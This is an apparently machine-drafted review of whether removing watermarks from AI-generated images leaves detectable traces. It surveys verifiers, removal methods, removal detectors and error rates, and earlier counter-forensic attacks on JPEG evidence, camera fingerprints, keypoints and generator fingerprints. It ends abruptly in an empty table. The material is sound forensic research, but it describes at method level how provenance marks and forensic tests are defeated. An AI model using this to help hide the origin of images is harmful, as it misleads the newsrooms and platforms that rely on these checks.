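# Whether attempts to remove AI watermarks leave detectable traces

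## Watermarks, removal and what counts as a trace

An AI watermark is a hidden signal that a company places in the images, sound or text its models produce so that a matching test, called a verifier, can later recognise the output as machine-made. In an image, the signal is a pattern too faint for a viewer to notice. The verifier usually needs a secret key. European Union rules that took effect in August 2026 require providers of generative systems to mark their output in machine-readable form, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Researchers have published many methods for removing watermarks, and since early 2026 several groups have studied whether those methods leave detectable traces.

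Suppose a newsroom receives a picture of a politician, and its verifier finds no watermark. The verifier would return the same result in three different cases. The picture may never have had a watermark, because it came from a camera or from a model whose makers don't add one. Ordinary processing (compression, resizing, cropping, filtering or AI editing done for other reasons) may have destroyed the watermark. Or somebody may have removed it on purpose.

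Watermarks can be lost by accident. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 watermarking methods against 34 ways of erasing them. Many modern watermarks tolerated moderate JPEG compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops, but many otherwise robust ones failed when the image was rotated by anything other than a right angle. Someone straightening a crooked horizon could therefore erase a watermark unintentionally. If deliberate removal leaves a recognisable pattern, an investigator has more evidence of why a watermark check failed. Without such a pattern, the cause stays ambiguous, as *RemTraceNet* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

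*Vanishing Watermarks*, a February 2026 study of editing with diffusion models (image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step), concluded that a message garbled by removal is hard to tell from an ordinary reading error. It also found no obvious, consistent artifacts in the cleaned images and called their detection an open problem. Two months later, *The Forensic Cost of Watermark Removal* (Evennou and Kijak, 2026) reported a classifier that detected artifacts from every removal method tested, though not equally well.

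### How a verifier reaches its verdict

An embedder takes an image and a key and returns a marked image. A verifier takes any image and the same key, computes a score, and compares it with a threshold.

In *The Stable Signature* (2023), Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues use a 48-bit message as the watermark. The verifier reads 48 bits from an image and counts how many match the message. An unmarked image should behave like 48 coin tosses, so about 24 bits match by chance. Fernandez and colleagues require 41 matches for a false-alarm rate of one in a million. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of 41 or more matches is about 0.3 in a million, while the chance of 40 or more is about 1.7 in a million, which exceeds the target rate.

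The assumption that bits from unmarked images behave like fair, independent coin tosses needs checking. Fernandez and colleagues found that the raw bits were biased and correlated, and had to correct for this. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of its own image watermark, avoids the assumption by calibrating against real images, both marked and unmarked.

A yes-or-no verdict hides how many bits matched. An image with 38 matching bits out of 48 gets the same "no watermark" result as an image with 24, although chance alone produces 38 or more only about three times in 100,000. A partial match could therefore sometimes reveal removal. When Evennou and Kijak applied four removal methods to images with a 256-bit watermark, one method left 64% of the bits correct on average, well above chance, even though 83% of its outputs failed verification. The other three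 reduced the average to 50%, the same as for an unwatermarked photograph. After a thorough removal, the score gives no evidence that a watermark was there, and any evidence has to come from elsewhere in the image.

### Where the watermark sits

Watermarking systems mark an image either during generation or afterwards. In systems that add the mark afterwards, such as SynthID, a trained network overlays a faint pattern on the finished image and a paired network reads it. This approach works on images from any model but slightly alters each one.

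Other systems build the mark into generation. Fernandez and colleagues retrain the last stage of the generator, the decoder that turns the model's compressed internal description into pixels, so that every picture it produces contains the message. Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, write the key into the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, as a pattern of rings among the noise's frequencies, and then let the model run as usual. To verify a picture, they run the model backwards to estimate the noise it started from, then measure how far that estimate lies from the key. The key shows up in the picture, if at all, as small differences in how the scene is arranged, rather than as a pattern laid over it.

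Where a watermark is located determines what a removal method has to disturb. If the watermark is in an image's fine detail, overwriting that detail may be enough. To remove a Tree-Ring watermark, the method has to alter the image so that running the generation process backward leads to the wrong noise.

### What removal methods change

*WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of watermark robustness, sorts removal methods into distortions, regeneration and adversarial attacks. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (Goonatilake and Ateniese, 2026) sorts them instead by where they intervene. Together, the two schemes give five families.

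Plain distortion is the oldest removal method. Compression, blur and added noise alter pixel values across the whole image, while rotation and cropping mostly move the pixels, so the verifier looks for the pattern in the wrong place. In pixel optimisation, a program searches for small changes that disrupt the features likely to carry a watermark, using a measure of visual similarity to keep the result close to the original. This changes pixel values but leaves the objects and layout in place.

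Regeneration passes the image through a generative model, which blurs or obscures its fine structure and then rebuilds it. The composition mostly survives, but the texture of skin, cloth and foliage is new, so a watermark carried by the old texture is lost. Related methods alter a model's internal representation of the image. They infer the compressed description, or the starting noise, from which a diffusion model could have produced the image, then shift it and generate the image again. The deliberate change is made inside the model, but it can affect every pixel.

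The last family of removal methods repaints many small patches of the image, one after another. A generative model fills in each patch, and an automatic check of image quality accepts or rejects the result. After dozens of these local edits, the image has drifted away from the marked version and the watermark has worn away, although the method never targets it.

All five methods replace the watermark with something else, whether rounding errors from compression, calculated perturbations or generated detail such as foliage. Evennou and Kijak describe removal by generative models as trading one detectable signal for another.

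### What a removal trace is evidence of

A removal trace is a statistical pattern that a removal method leaves in its outputs and that distinguishes them from clean images. A removal detector is a classifier trained on examples of both kinds of image. It does not look for the watermark and needs no key.

A trace is therefore different from a remnant of the watermark, and a well-designed study distinguishes between them. Yang and colleagues train their detectors against untouched images both with and without watermarks, so that a detector cannot succeed merely by detecting a watermark. Evennou and Kijak add that a detector tuned to the removal of one particular watermark would indicate a weakness in that watermark, since it would mean that the watermark has a signature that a forger could also learn.

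Some watermarks put a stricter limit on what a trace can prove. Goonatilake and Ateniese work with watermarks designed so that nobody without the key can feasibly tell marked images from unmarked ones. If some test could tell the two apart after the same removal method had been run on both, anyone could identify marked images without the key by running the method and then the test. The design rules that out. For these watermarks, a trace therefore shows that a removal method was run on the file but not that the file had a watermark, because an ordinary photo put through the same software would produce the same evidence.

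A clean image is one that has not been through a removal method, but each study assembles its own collection of clean images. Goonatilake and Ateniese mix photographs, artworks and generated pictures, and include lightly edited copies. Evennou and Kijak use photographs from a standard research collection, together with watermarked copies of them. An error rate measured on one collection may therefore not hold on another.

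### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A removal detector gives each image a score and flags those at or above a chosen threshold. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 clean images and 1,000 that have been through a removal method, every processed image scores between 0.80 and 0.90, while 995 clean images score below 0.80 and five score above 0.90. With the threshold at 0.80, the detector flags all the processed images, a true-positive rate of 100%, and five clean ones, a false-positive rate of 0.5%. If the platform using the detector can tolerate only one false flag per 1,000 clean images, the threshold has to rise above 0.90, and the true-positive rate drops to zero.

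AUROC, a common summary score, does not show this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen processed image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The imaginary detector has an AUROC of 0.995 but detects nothing at the stricter setting. For this reason, An et al. and Gowal et al. both prefer to report the true-positive rate at a low, stated false-positive rate, and the same caution applies to removal detectors.

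The acceptable false-positive rate depends on how many images are checked. Evennou and Kijak note that at a rate of 0.1%, a platform that handles a million images a day would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. If another 1,000 of the million had been through a removal method and the detector caught 900, more than half of the flagged images would be false positives.

When the researchers choose the threshold also matters. Goonatilake and Ateniese set theirs on a separate batch of images, aiming for 1% false positives, and fix it before the test. Yang and colleagues choose a threshold from the test results, separately for each combination of watermark and removal method. They present the resulting figures as descriptive. A working system could do worse because it has to commit to a threshold in advance.

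### Three conditions on the same image

Studies of watermark removal have traditionally counted an attempt as successful when the verifier no longer detects the watermark and the picture still looks good. Goonatilake and Ateniese argue that this is not enough, because the point of removing a watermark is to pass the picture off as ordinary. They require that the verifier no longer detects the watermark, that the released image stays close to the marked original, and that a removal detector does not flag it.

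Goonatilake and Ateniese measure closeness with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. A program feeds both images through a neural network trained to recognise objects and compares the network's internal activations layer by layer (Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer, 2024, *AEROBLADE*). Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, calibrated the measure on a large set of human judgements of similarity. Identical images score 0. Goonatilake and Ateniese allow scores up to 0.35, a limit they chose for their own evaluation and do not present as a general threshold for what people notice. Gowal and colleagues do not trust any automatic measure to settle what people notice and rely on human raters.

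All three conditions must hold for the same image. If a method removes the watermark from half of its inputs but ruins those images, and leaves the other half intact but still watermarked, it scores 50% on removal and 50% on quality. None of its outputs meet all three conditions, although multiplying the two rates would give a success rate of 25%.

Escaping one detector also doesn't show that a removal method leaves no trace. Goonatilake and Ateniese call the property of leaving no trace forensic stealth, and define it with a guessing game. The investigator knows which removal method is in use and may study many labelled examples of its outputs and of clean images. A coin toss then decides whether the investigator is shown an output or a clean image, and the investigator guesses which it is. The investigator's advantage is twice the distance between their success rate and one half, so it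 is 0 for pure guessing and 0.98 for someone who is right 99% of the time. A method has forensic stealth only if no practical test that works from the image alone gains more than a negligible advantage. Beating any number of detectors therefore can't prove stealth, since a single good detector is enough to refute it.

Not everyone who removes a watermark needs to hide the removal. A spammer who wants to avoid an automatic "AI-generated" label only needs the verifier to find no watermark, unless the platform runs further checks. Evennou and Kijak imagine a platform that looks for traces of removal whenever it finds no watermark.

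### Detecting removal and detecting AI images

A removal detector is easy to confuse with the better-known kind of tool that estimates whether an image came from a generative model, but the two should often disagree. For example, only the better-known tool should flag an untouched image from a generator that adds no watermark, and only the removal detector should flag a camera photograph after someone has removed its watermark by altering the pixels. Neither tool identifies the particular system an image came from, which is the sense of provenance that Gowal and colleagues care about.

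In practice, traces of removal are hard to separate from traces of AI generation, because regeneration runs the picture through the same sort of model that makes AI images. A carelessly trained removal detector could learn to recognise diffusion models instead of removal. Evennou and Kijak tried to prevent this by including in the training data a removal method that perturbs pixels without using an image generator. Their detector then flagged one of 1,000 untouched pictures from the image generator FLUX.1.

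That is encouraging, though less so than it looks. The test used a strict threshold, set for one false flag per 1,000 photographs, and at that threshold the detector also missed about three quarters of the images that a FLUX-based removal method had rebuilt. A detector that rarely flags FLUX output of any kind would produce both results.

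## Disguised JPEG compression and how the disguise was detected

Editing or compressing a photograph leaves statistical traces that analysts can often detect. Counter-forensics is the practice of hiding or forging those traces to mislead analysts. It is the closest precedent for watermark removal, and researchers have tested for more than a decade whether the hiding leaves traces of its own. In *Counter-Forensics*, Böhme and Kirchner (2012) compare an editing trace to an unintentional watermark. They also observe that people attacking real watermarks tried to remove the signal but made no particular effort to keep the removal statistically undetectable.

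### The first disguises

Kirchner and Böhme began in 2007 with resampling, which happens whenever software resizes or rotates a picture. The software computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones. The new grid of pixels lines up with the old one in a repeating pattern, so the weights repeat too, and neighbouring pixels depend on each other at regular intervals. This produces sharp peaks in a frequency spectrum.

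To hide the peaks, Kirchner and Böhme broke up the regularity. They split the picture into coarse and fine detail, jittered the positions from which the software sampled the fine detail, and ran the coarse part through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. In tests on up to 200 images, with the detector set to 1% false positives, detection rates fell substantially, but 10–20% of the disguised images were still detectable. They suspected that the method might leave new kinds of traces. Li, Luo and colleagues (2015) confirmed this in *Identification of Image Operations Based on Steganalytic Features*, where they trained a detector on pictures disguised in this way and classified more than 99% of their test images correctly.

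### What counts as a successful disguise

Böhme and Kirchner describe forensic analysis as a rule that assigns an image to a class, such as "original" or "processed". A counter-forensic attack succeeds if it alters the image so that the rule assigns it to a different class, the picture keeps its meaning, and the counterfeiter can find the altered version with a realistic amount of computation.

That definition covers only one rule. A stricter standard compares P₀, the probability distribution of the images that the counterfeiter wants to imitate, with P₁, the distribution of the disguised images. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ P₀(I) log(P₀(I)/P₁(I)), summed over all possible images I, measures how much the two differ. Böhme and Kirchner call an attack ε-reliable if D is at most ε. If D is zero, the distributions are identical and no test can do better than guessing. Goonatilake and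 Ateniese's forensic stealth is a related standard, limited to tests that somebody could run in practice.

Nobody can calculate D for photographs, because the distribution of authentic images is "arguably unknowable" (Böhme and Kirchner, *Media Forensics*, 2016). Analysts and counterfeiters both have to use simplified models, such as a histogram of one quantity. A disguise that fits one analyst's model perfectly can fail when another analyst measures something else.

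Böhme and Kirchner's 2012 chapter also supplied the field's vocabulary. A targeted attack exploits a weakness in one known test, while a universal attack preserves enough of an image's statistics to pass tests the counterfeiter has never seen. Combining targeted attacks doesn't generally produce a universal one, since each can disturb what another has repaired. Attacks also differ in timing. In an integrated attack, such as the resampling disguise, the counterfeiter changes the editing step so that the trace never forms. In a post-processing attack, the counterfeiter removes traces from the finished image. The JPEG disguise and the removal of a watermark from a finished picture are both closer to post-processing.

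### Filling the gaps that JPEG leaves

JPEG compression makes files smaller by discarding detail. The software cuts a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 numbers, called DCT coefficients. Each coefficient measures how strongly a particular pattern, from smooth to fine, appears in the block. The software divides each coefficient by a step size, rounds the result to a whole number and stores it. A program that opens the file multiplies the stored number by the same step size.

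Suppose the step size for one pattern is 10. A coefficient of 23 is divided by 10 to give 2.3, rounded to 2, and restored as 20. Every other value between 15 and 25 also comes back as 20. A histogram of this coefficient across all the blocks therefore has clusters at multiples of 10 with gaps between them. The program also rounds the decompressed pixels to whole numbers, which spreads the clusters slightly but leaves the gaps. The histogram for a photograph that has never been compressed is a smooth hump. Saving the picture in an uncompressed format does not remove the gaps.

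Most JPEG compression is done for innocent reasons, so traces of it matter mainly when they contradict what someone has claimed about an image. Böhme and Kirchner imagine a court case about a traffic accident in which one party presents files as the camera's raw originals. Signs of JPEG compression in those files would suggest that they are counterfeit.

In 2010 Matthew Stamm and colleagues published a way to fill the gaps. In natural photographs, the coefficients for almost every pattern roughly follow a Laplace distribution, whose density (λ/2)·exp(−λ|x|) peaks sharply at zero. Stamm's team estimated λ from the clusters that compression had left, then added random noise to spread each cluster over the interval it came from, in the proportions the distribution predicts. The coefficients at 20 were spread between 15 and 25, with more of them near 15.

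The disguised images had convincing histograms. Stamm and colleagues disguised 244 images at three levels of compression and tested them with a standard program for estimating compression history. It detected compression in 4% of the lightly compressed images, 7% of the middle group and 18% of the most heavily compressed. Böhme and Kirchner point out that the original publication gives no false-positive rate, so it is unclear how far 4% is above the rate for photographs that had never been compressed.

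JPEG leaves a second trace in the mismatches that often appear where neighbouring blocks meet. In follow-up work, Stamm and colleagues hid these mismatches by applying a median filter and adding more noise.

### Why the noise was detectable

The noise restores the histogram but adds error to the picture. The coefficient that compression changed from 23 to 20 might be moved to 17 by the disguise. Over thousands of blocks, roughly the right number of coefficients land near 17, but this one is now 6 away from its original value instead of 3. If the original values are spread evenly across the interval, replacing them with fresh random draws doubles the average squared error, from 100/12 (about 8.3) to 100/6 (about 16.7).

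Luo, Zi and colleagues (2018), in *Anti-forensics of JPEG Compression Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, compared disguised pictures with the uncompressed originals, using 4,000 test images. At JPEG quality 75, on a scale where higher numbers mean lighter compression, adding the noise lowered the average peak signal-to-noise ratio from 38.4 to 34.4 decibels, which means the squared error grew to about two and a half times its earlier level.

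The coefficients in a real photograph also depend on each other. An edge that crosses a block produces large values for several patterns at once, and it often continues into the next block. Noise chosen to fit each pattern's histogram separately doesn't reproduce these relations. In a patch of clear sky, it appears as grain. The problem doesn't show in a histogram, which counts values one at a time. Counting pairs of neighbouring values can reveal it, and *Double compressed doctored image anti-forensics with statistical forensics analysis*, a thesis on JPEG disguises, builds a detector from tables of these counts.

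Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro (2011), in *Countering JPEG anti-forensics*, detected the added noise by compressing the suspect picture again at several quality settings and measuring how noisy each result was. Suppose the disguise has changed two coefficients of 20 to 17 and 24. Compressing with a step size of 7 rounds them to 14 and 21, so they still differ. Compressing with the original step size of 10 rounds both back to 20, which removes the added noise. A sudden change in noisiness between neighbouring quality settings therefore reveals both the disguise and the setting used in the original compression.

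On a large set of images, this test detected 97% of the forgeries. A fuller study two years later, *Revealing the Traces of JPEG Compression Anti-Forensics* (Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro, 2013), reported an average accuracy of 93%, which rose above 99% when nearly lossless compression was left out. Compression that light uses small step sizes, so the disguise adds little noise to detect.

Lai and Böhme studied the disguise in 2011, using two sets of 800 uncompressed greyscale images. They noticed that Stamm's estimate of λ sometimes has no solution, for example when compression has rounded every coefficient for a pattern to zero, and built a test for this flaw. They then repaired the disguise and built another test that detected the repaired version. Kim, Ahn and Lee (2021), in *End-to-End Anti-Forensics Network of Single and Double JPEG Detection*, explain the central idea of this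 second test, called calibration. The analyst crops the picture by four pixels in each direction, so that the new 8 × 8 blocks straddle the old boundaries, and compares the variance of the fine-detail coefficients before and after. An untouched photograph has no special relation to the grid, so cropping changes the variance little. In a disguised picture, both the compression and the added noise followed the old grid, so cropping changes the variance more.

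### A better disguise that was easier to detect

Li and colleagues compared several detectors on 10,000 greyscale photographs, which they compressed at random quality settings from 75 to 99 and then disguised. They used half the photographs for training and half for testing. The table gives the share of images that each detector correctly classified as disguised or untouched. Random guessing would score 50%. The middle row shows the stronger of two detectors from an earlier paper, probably Lai and Böhme's.

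| Detector | Noise added | Noise added and block edges smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Recompression and noisiness | 74.5% | 50.0% |
| Stronger of the earlier pair | 89.6% | 63.7% |
| Trained on disguised images | 96.4% | 99.97% |

The recompression test did worse here than in Valenzise and colleagues' own study, partly because the set included very light compression. Its accuracy was 89% at quality 75 but only 59% at quality 95. The test failed completely once a median filter had smoothed the block edges, because it detects only the grain, which the filter removes.

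The smoothing that defeated the specialised test made the disguise easier for the trained detector to find. A median filter removes most pixels that are brighter or darker than the neighbours on both sides, which are common in natural photographs. Li and colleagues' detector used 34,671 measurements of how nearby pixels relate, which other researchers had developed to find messages hidden in pictures. A modern method of hiding messages might change 9% of the pixels, each by a single brightness level, while the full JPEG disguise changed 86% of them, usually by much more.

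Detection depended heavily on the training examples. Luo and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise ordinary JPEG compression, without showing it any disguised pictures. On full-size test images at quality 75, it recognised 97% of the ordinary JPEGs but none of the pictures disguised with Stamm's combination of noise and smoothing. Li and colleagues' detector, which was trained on examples of that combination, was almost never wrong. Escaping a detector trained only on the original trace is therefore weak evidence that a disguise is undetectable.

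The same caution applies to Luo and colleagues' own disguise. They trained one neural network to rebuild compressed pictures while a second network learned to distinguish the results from uncompressed photographs. The rebuilt pictures were slightly closer to the originals than the JPEGs were, so the disguise no longer reduced image quality. The JPEG detector flagged only 0.4% of them at quality 75 and full size. But they did not report how well a new detector would do if trained on the finished outputs.

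### Disguises built to beat the tests

Other counterfeiting methods were designed to fix the flaws that the published tests detected. Valenzise and colleagues first tried a version of the noise that did less visible damage, but reported in *The cost of JPEG compression anti-forensics* (2011) that it still did not completely conceal the forgery. In *Detectability-quality trade-off in JPEG counter-forensics* (2014), they added a denoising step to test the limits of the detectors.

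In *A variational approach to JPEG anti-forensics* (2013), Fan and colleagues smoothed the block edges by mathematical optimisation and adjusted the image until the calibration test no longer detected the compression. In *JPEG anti-forensics with improved tradeoff between forensic undetectability and image quality* (2014), they smoothed the block edges before adding any noise. This recovered some of the lost coefficient information, which let them fit the noise to local conditions in the picture. They then evened out the histogram while changing the picture's appearance as little as they could, smoothed the edges again and corrected the statistics that the known detectors measured.

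Fan and colleagues' disguise worked against the tests it was built for. Kim and colleagues ran six published detectors, each based on a single measurement, on 12,000 test images. The detectors, which included the recompression and calibration tests, performed close to chance against the disguise. The disguise reduced image quality, though, leaving the pictures further from the uncompressed originals than the JPEGs had been, especially where the compression had been light. Kim and colleagues' own neural network also brought the six detectors close to chance. It did less damage to the images but blurred them slightly.

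Kim and colleagues then saved the disguised pictures as JPEGs again, as a forger might to pass off an edited picture as one compressed only once. A neural network that examined coefficient histograms mostly missed Fan and colleagues' disguise, but one that examined pixels caught it more often, particularly after heavy compression. The noise that made the histograms look natural seems to have damaged the pixels, as it had in Stamm's original method. Kim and colleagues' own disguise escaped the pixel network far more often than Fan and colleagues' did, but both networks had been trained on single and double compression, not on disguised pictures. It remains unknown whether a detector trained to recognise Kim and colleagues' disguised pictures would catch them.

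### Whether every disguise leaves a trace

Hiding one trace of JPEG compression tends to create another, and a detector trained on disguised images can often find it, but some disguises are much harder to detect than others. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the conclusion Valenzise and colleagues reached in their study of costs, that JPEG disguises are "bound to leave characteristic traces".

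Li and colleagues found the clearest examples outside JPEG. Increasing a picture's contrast leaves gaps and spikes in the histogram of its brightness values, and published disguises hide these. Li and colleagues' trained detector reached 87% accuracy against one such disguise but only 73% against another. They attribute the lower figure to the second method's imitation of processing inside a camera, which leaves fewer unusual artifacts. A watermark remover whose side effects resembled normal camera processing might be hard to detect for the same reason.

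An accuracy of 96.4% means about one mistake in every 28 images, which is far too many for large-scale screening. The clean images were also unusually clean. They were greyscale photographs with no compression and no filtering after their initial preparation. On the same collection, Li and colleagues' measurements separated untouched photographs from ordinary JPEGs with 98% accuracy and from median-filtered pictures with 100%. A detector trained only on disguised and untouched pictures could therefore flag a noisy photograph that someone had merely smoothed. Li and colleagues did show that a classifier using these measurements could distinguish among untouched pictures and eleven kinds of ordinary processing with an average accuracy of 98%, but none of the eleven was a disguise.

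In their survey *Adversarial Multimedia Forensics*, Barni, Stamm and Tondi (2018) warn that an analyst who trains a detector on a known disguise assumes the counterfeiter will keep using it. If the counterfeiter adapts and the analyst retrains, they write, the two enter a "never-ending loop". The counterfeiter cannot, however, change forgeries already in circulation. A picture disguised with the 2007 resampling method might have passed every test available that year, but an analyst could still have caught it in 2015 with Li and colleagues' detector.

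## Attacks on camera noise, keypoints and generator fingerprints

The JPEG disguises hid what had been done to a picture. Other attacks target evidence of where a picture came from, which is closer to what a watermark provides. Every digital camera leaves its own faint pattern in the pictures it takes, and AI image generators leave patterns too. Researchers have copied a camera's pattern onto other pictures and erased the patterns left by generators. They have also deleted the small image features that analysts use to find duplicated regions.

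### How a camera's noise identifies it

Small manufacturing differences between the light-sensitive cells on a camera's sensor make some pixels slightly too bright and others slightly too dark, in the same places in every picture. A pixel that should have brightness I₀ comes out at roughly I₀(1 + K) plus random noise, where K is that cell's fixed deviation. The K values of all the cells make up the camera's fingerprint.

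To estimate the fingerprint, an analyst collects pictures from the camera, runs a denoising filter on each one and subtracts the filtered version from the original. The remainder, or noise residual, contains the fingerprint, random noise and fine scene detail that the filter removed, such as strands of hair. Averaging the residuals from many pictures cancels most of what varies between them and leaves what they share. The usual estimate is K̂ = Σ WᵢIᵢ / Σ Iᵢ², where Wᵢ is the residual of picture Iᵢ. The formula gives more weight to bright areas, where the fingerprint is stronger.

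To trace a disputed picture, an analyst extracts its residual and compares it with stored fingerprints from candidate cameras (Kirchner, 2022). One common score measures how far the correlation between the residual and a fingerprint stands out when the two are aligned, compared with when one is shifted, and the correlation peaks sharply if the fingerprint is from the right camera.

Anyone with enough of a camera's pictures can make the same estimate. Suppose Alice posts her photographs online, and Eve wants to frame her as the source of an incriminating picture taken with another camera. Eve estimates the fingerprint from Alice's posts and adds it to the picture, which now appears to match Alice's camera. Böhme and Kirchner point out that the noise of the camera that took the picture is still there in distorted form. An unexpectedly strong match to a second camera should therefore make an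 investigator suspicious, but the investigator needs that second camera's fingerprint to make the comparison.

### The triangle test

In *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, Goljan, Fridrich and Chen developed a way to expose this kind of forgery, and they published a fuller account in 2011. Alice doesn't need to know anything about Eve's camera. The method works because Eve's averaging is imperfect, which leaves a faint trace of every photograph she used in her estimate of the fingerprint. She plants these traces along with the fingerprint, so the forged picture resembles each stolen photograph more closely than two pictures from the same camera should resemble each other.

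The triangle test involves three comparisons. Alice compares the disputed picture with her camera's fingerprint, which she has estimated from fresh pictures, and does the same for one of her public photographs. From these two correlations she predicts how strongly the two pictures should correlate if they share nothing except the fingerprint. She then measures their actual correlation, and if it is well above the prediction, Eve probably used that photograph.

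The evidence fades as Eve averages more photographs, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the residual of every picture, including the forgery, has a correlation of 0.1 with the fingerprint. Two pictures that share only the fingerprint should then correlate at 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If Eve averaged N photographs, the leftover adds about 0.99/N to the correlation between the forgery and each of them. With 50 photographs, the total is about 0.03, three times the prediction. With 1,000, it is about 0.011. Chance alone moves the correlation between two ten-megapixel pictures by about 0.0003, so the excess of 0.001 could still be detectable under ideal conditions, but a small error in Alice's prediction would hide it. Planting the pattern more faintly would also shrink the leftovers, but it would weaken the false match Eve needs.

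Quiring and Kirchner (2015), in *Fragile Sensor Fingerprint Camera Identification*, confirm that the test becomes less reliable as the number of stolen photographs grows. Alice also doesn't know which photographs Eve took, so she may have to test everything she has ever published. A pooled version of the test combines the evidence from many photographs. In the calculation above, the excess for a single photograph shrinks as 1/N. If Alice pools all N stolen photographs and their chance fluctuations are independent, the combined evidence weakens only as 1/√N.

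Forgers adapted to both versions of the triangle test. Li, Luo and colleagues (2017) spread each stolen photograph's contribution thinly and unevenly across the forgery, leaving less of it to detect, in *Anti-Forensics of Camera Identification and the Triangle Test by Improved Fingerprint-Copy Attack*. Barni, Nakano-Miyatake and colleagues (2018) report in *Countering the pooled triangle test for PRNU-based camera identification* that earlier attacks generally worked only against the single-photograph test. Their own attack also greatly reduced the accuracy of the pooled test.

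### A part of the fingerprint that JPEG destroys

Quiring and Kirchner proposed a defence that depends on Alice having better data than Eve. Alice's camera can save raw files, which contain the sensor's data before any lossy compression, but she publishes only JPEGs. Eve wants her forgery to pass as one of Alice's raw files. JPEG compression damages the finest detail most, so Eve's estimate of the fine part of the fingerprint is poor, even if her estimate of the rest is good. Alice can estimate the whole fingerprint from her raw files. She can therefore check only the fine part, which Quiring and Kirchner call the fragile fingerprint.

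Tests of the idea used 6,390 uncompressed photographs from seven Nikon cameras. The table shows how closely a forger's estimate correlated with the owner's when the forger had 4,648 JPEGs from one camera. The right-hand column covers one of the narrower bands of fine detail tested.

| JPEG quality | Whole fingerprint | Fine detail only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| 95 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| 90 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
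| 80 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

At JPEG quality 90, the forger recovered much of the whole fingerprint but almost none of its fine detail. Increasing the number of JPEGs from 2,000 to 4,648 raised the fine-detail correlation only from 0.017 to 0.024. The fragile fingerprint therefore resists forgery even when the forger has thousands of photographs, which is when the triangle test is weakest.

The top row shows that JPEGs saved at the highest quality reveal much of the fine pattern. This is the main risk for Alice, because the defence fails if she publishes many of them. The defence also covers only pictures presented as raw files, because a genuine photograph loses the fragile fingerprint as soon as Alice saves it as an ordinary JPEG. The fingerprint's absence from a JPEG is therefore not evidence of forgery.

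### Deleting the features that reveal copied regions

Someone can hide a car in a photograph, or add a second missile to a launch, by copying one part of the picture and pasting it over another. To find such copies, analysts often use SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), an algorithm that picks out distinctive spots, called keypoints, such as corners and blobs. SIFT describes the area around each keypoint with 128 numbers that change little when someone rotates or resizes the region. A copied region therefore produces pairs of keypoints with nearly identical numbers.

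Amerini, Barni and colleagues (2013), in *Removal and injection of keypoints for SIFT-based copy-move counter-forensics*, describe a typical detector. For each keypoint, it finds the two others in the picture whose descriptions are closest to its description. It counts the closest as a match if its distance is less than 0.6 times that of the second closest, since a true copy should be much closer than any chance resemblance. If at least four matches link the same two areas, the detector reports a copied region.

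An attacker can prevent the matches by altering the picture slightly around a keypoint until SIFT no longer detects it. Breaking a match takes only one deletion, so the attacker can divide the deletions between the original region and the copy. But grass, brick and foliage normally contain many keypoints, so a textured area with very few is suspicious. When Amerini and colleagues wrote, the only way to notice this was to look at where the keypoints were. They anticipated automatic detectors and tried to defeat them by adding fake keypoints to the emptied areas, with descriptions different enough from the originals to avoid a new match.

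Much the same team then built three detectors, which look for textured regions where keypoints are missing or oddly distributed (Costanzo, Amerini and colleagues, *Forensic Analysis of SIFT Keypoint Removal and Injection*, 2014). They tested them on the leading removal methods and then on forgeries in which fake keypoints covered up the removal. Those forgeries escaped the SIFT-based copy detectors, but the new detectors exposed them. One likely reason is that the fake keypoints did not fully replace the removed ones. Caldelli, Amerini and Costanzo, in *SIFT Match Removal and Keypoint Preservation Through Dominant Orientation Shift*, note that attackers typically manage to add fewer keypoints than they removed.

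In 2015, Caldelli and colleagues instead left the keypoints in place. SIFT measures each description relative to the main direction of the edges around the keypoint, so they replaced the surroundings of one keypoint in each matching pair with a similar-looking patch whose main direction was slightly different. SIFT still found a keypoint there, but the 128 numbers describing it had changed. In ten forged pictures, the more effective version of this attack left about 82% of the keypoints but only 5.5% of the matches. Eight of the ten had fewer than four matches left, too few for the detector that Amerini and colleagues describe.

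This attack removes most of the evidence that the 2014 detectors rely on, although nearly a fifth of the keypoints still disappeared. It also adds a new kind of evidence to the forged picture, dozens of tiny patches from unrelated photographs. Caldelli and colleagues measured how much the patches degraded the picture but did not test whether a detector could find them.

### Erasing a generator's fingerprint

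AI image generators leave regularities in their pictures, such as a shortage of fine detail or an unnatural balance of frequencies, which differ enough between generators to serve as fingerprints. Unlike detecting a watermark, detecting a fingerprint requires no key or cooperation from the company that made the model. But the fingerprint is a by-product of how the model works, so nobody designed it to survive an attack.

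Yao and Juarez (2025), in *Smudged Fingerprints*, tested 14 methods for identifying which of 12 generators had made a picture. All 12 were trained on the same collection of face photographs. Yao and Juarez attacked only pictures that the method had identified correctly. They counted a removal as successful if the method then named the wrong generator, and a forgery as successful if it named a particular wrong generator that they had picked at random.

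The study covers three kinds of attacker, who differ in how much they know about the identification system. The strongest has full access to the system and can calculate which pixel changes will mislead it. The second knows only which generators are on the system's list, so it collects pictures from each, trains a substitute system and looks for changes that mislead the substitute, hoping they will also mislead the real one. The weakest knows nothing about the system and lightly blurs, compresses or resizes the picture, or adds a little noise.

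With full access, removal succeeded more than 80% of the time against 11 of the 14 methods. With a substitute system, it succeeded more than 50% of the time against nine of them. For six methods, at least one of the light edits changed the answer for more than half of the pictures. The table gives the results for five methods, in per cent. Random guessing would identify the right generator about 8% of the time.

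| What the method examines | Correct on untouched pictures | Removal, full access | Removal, substitute system | Removal, best light edit | Forgery, full access | Forgery, substitute system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
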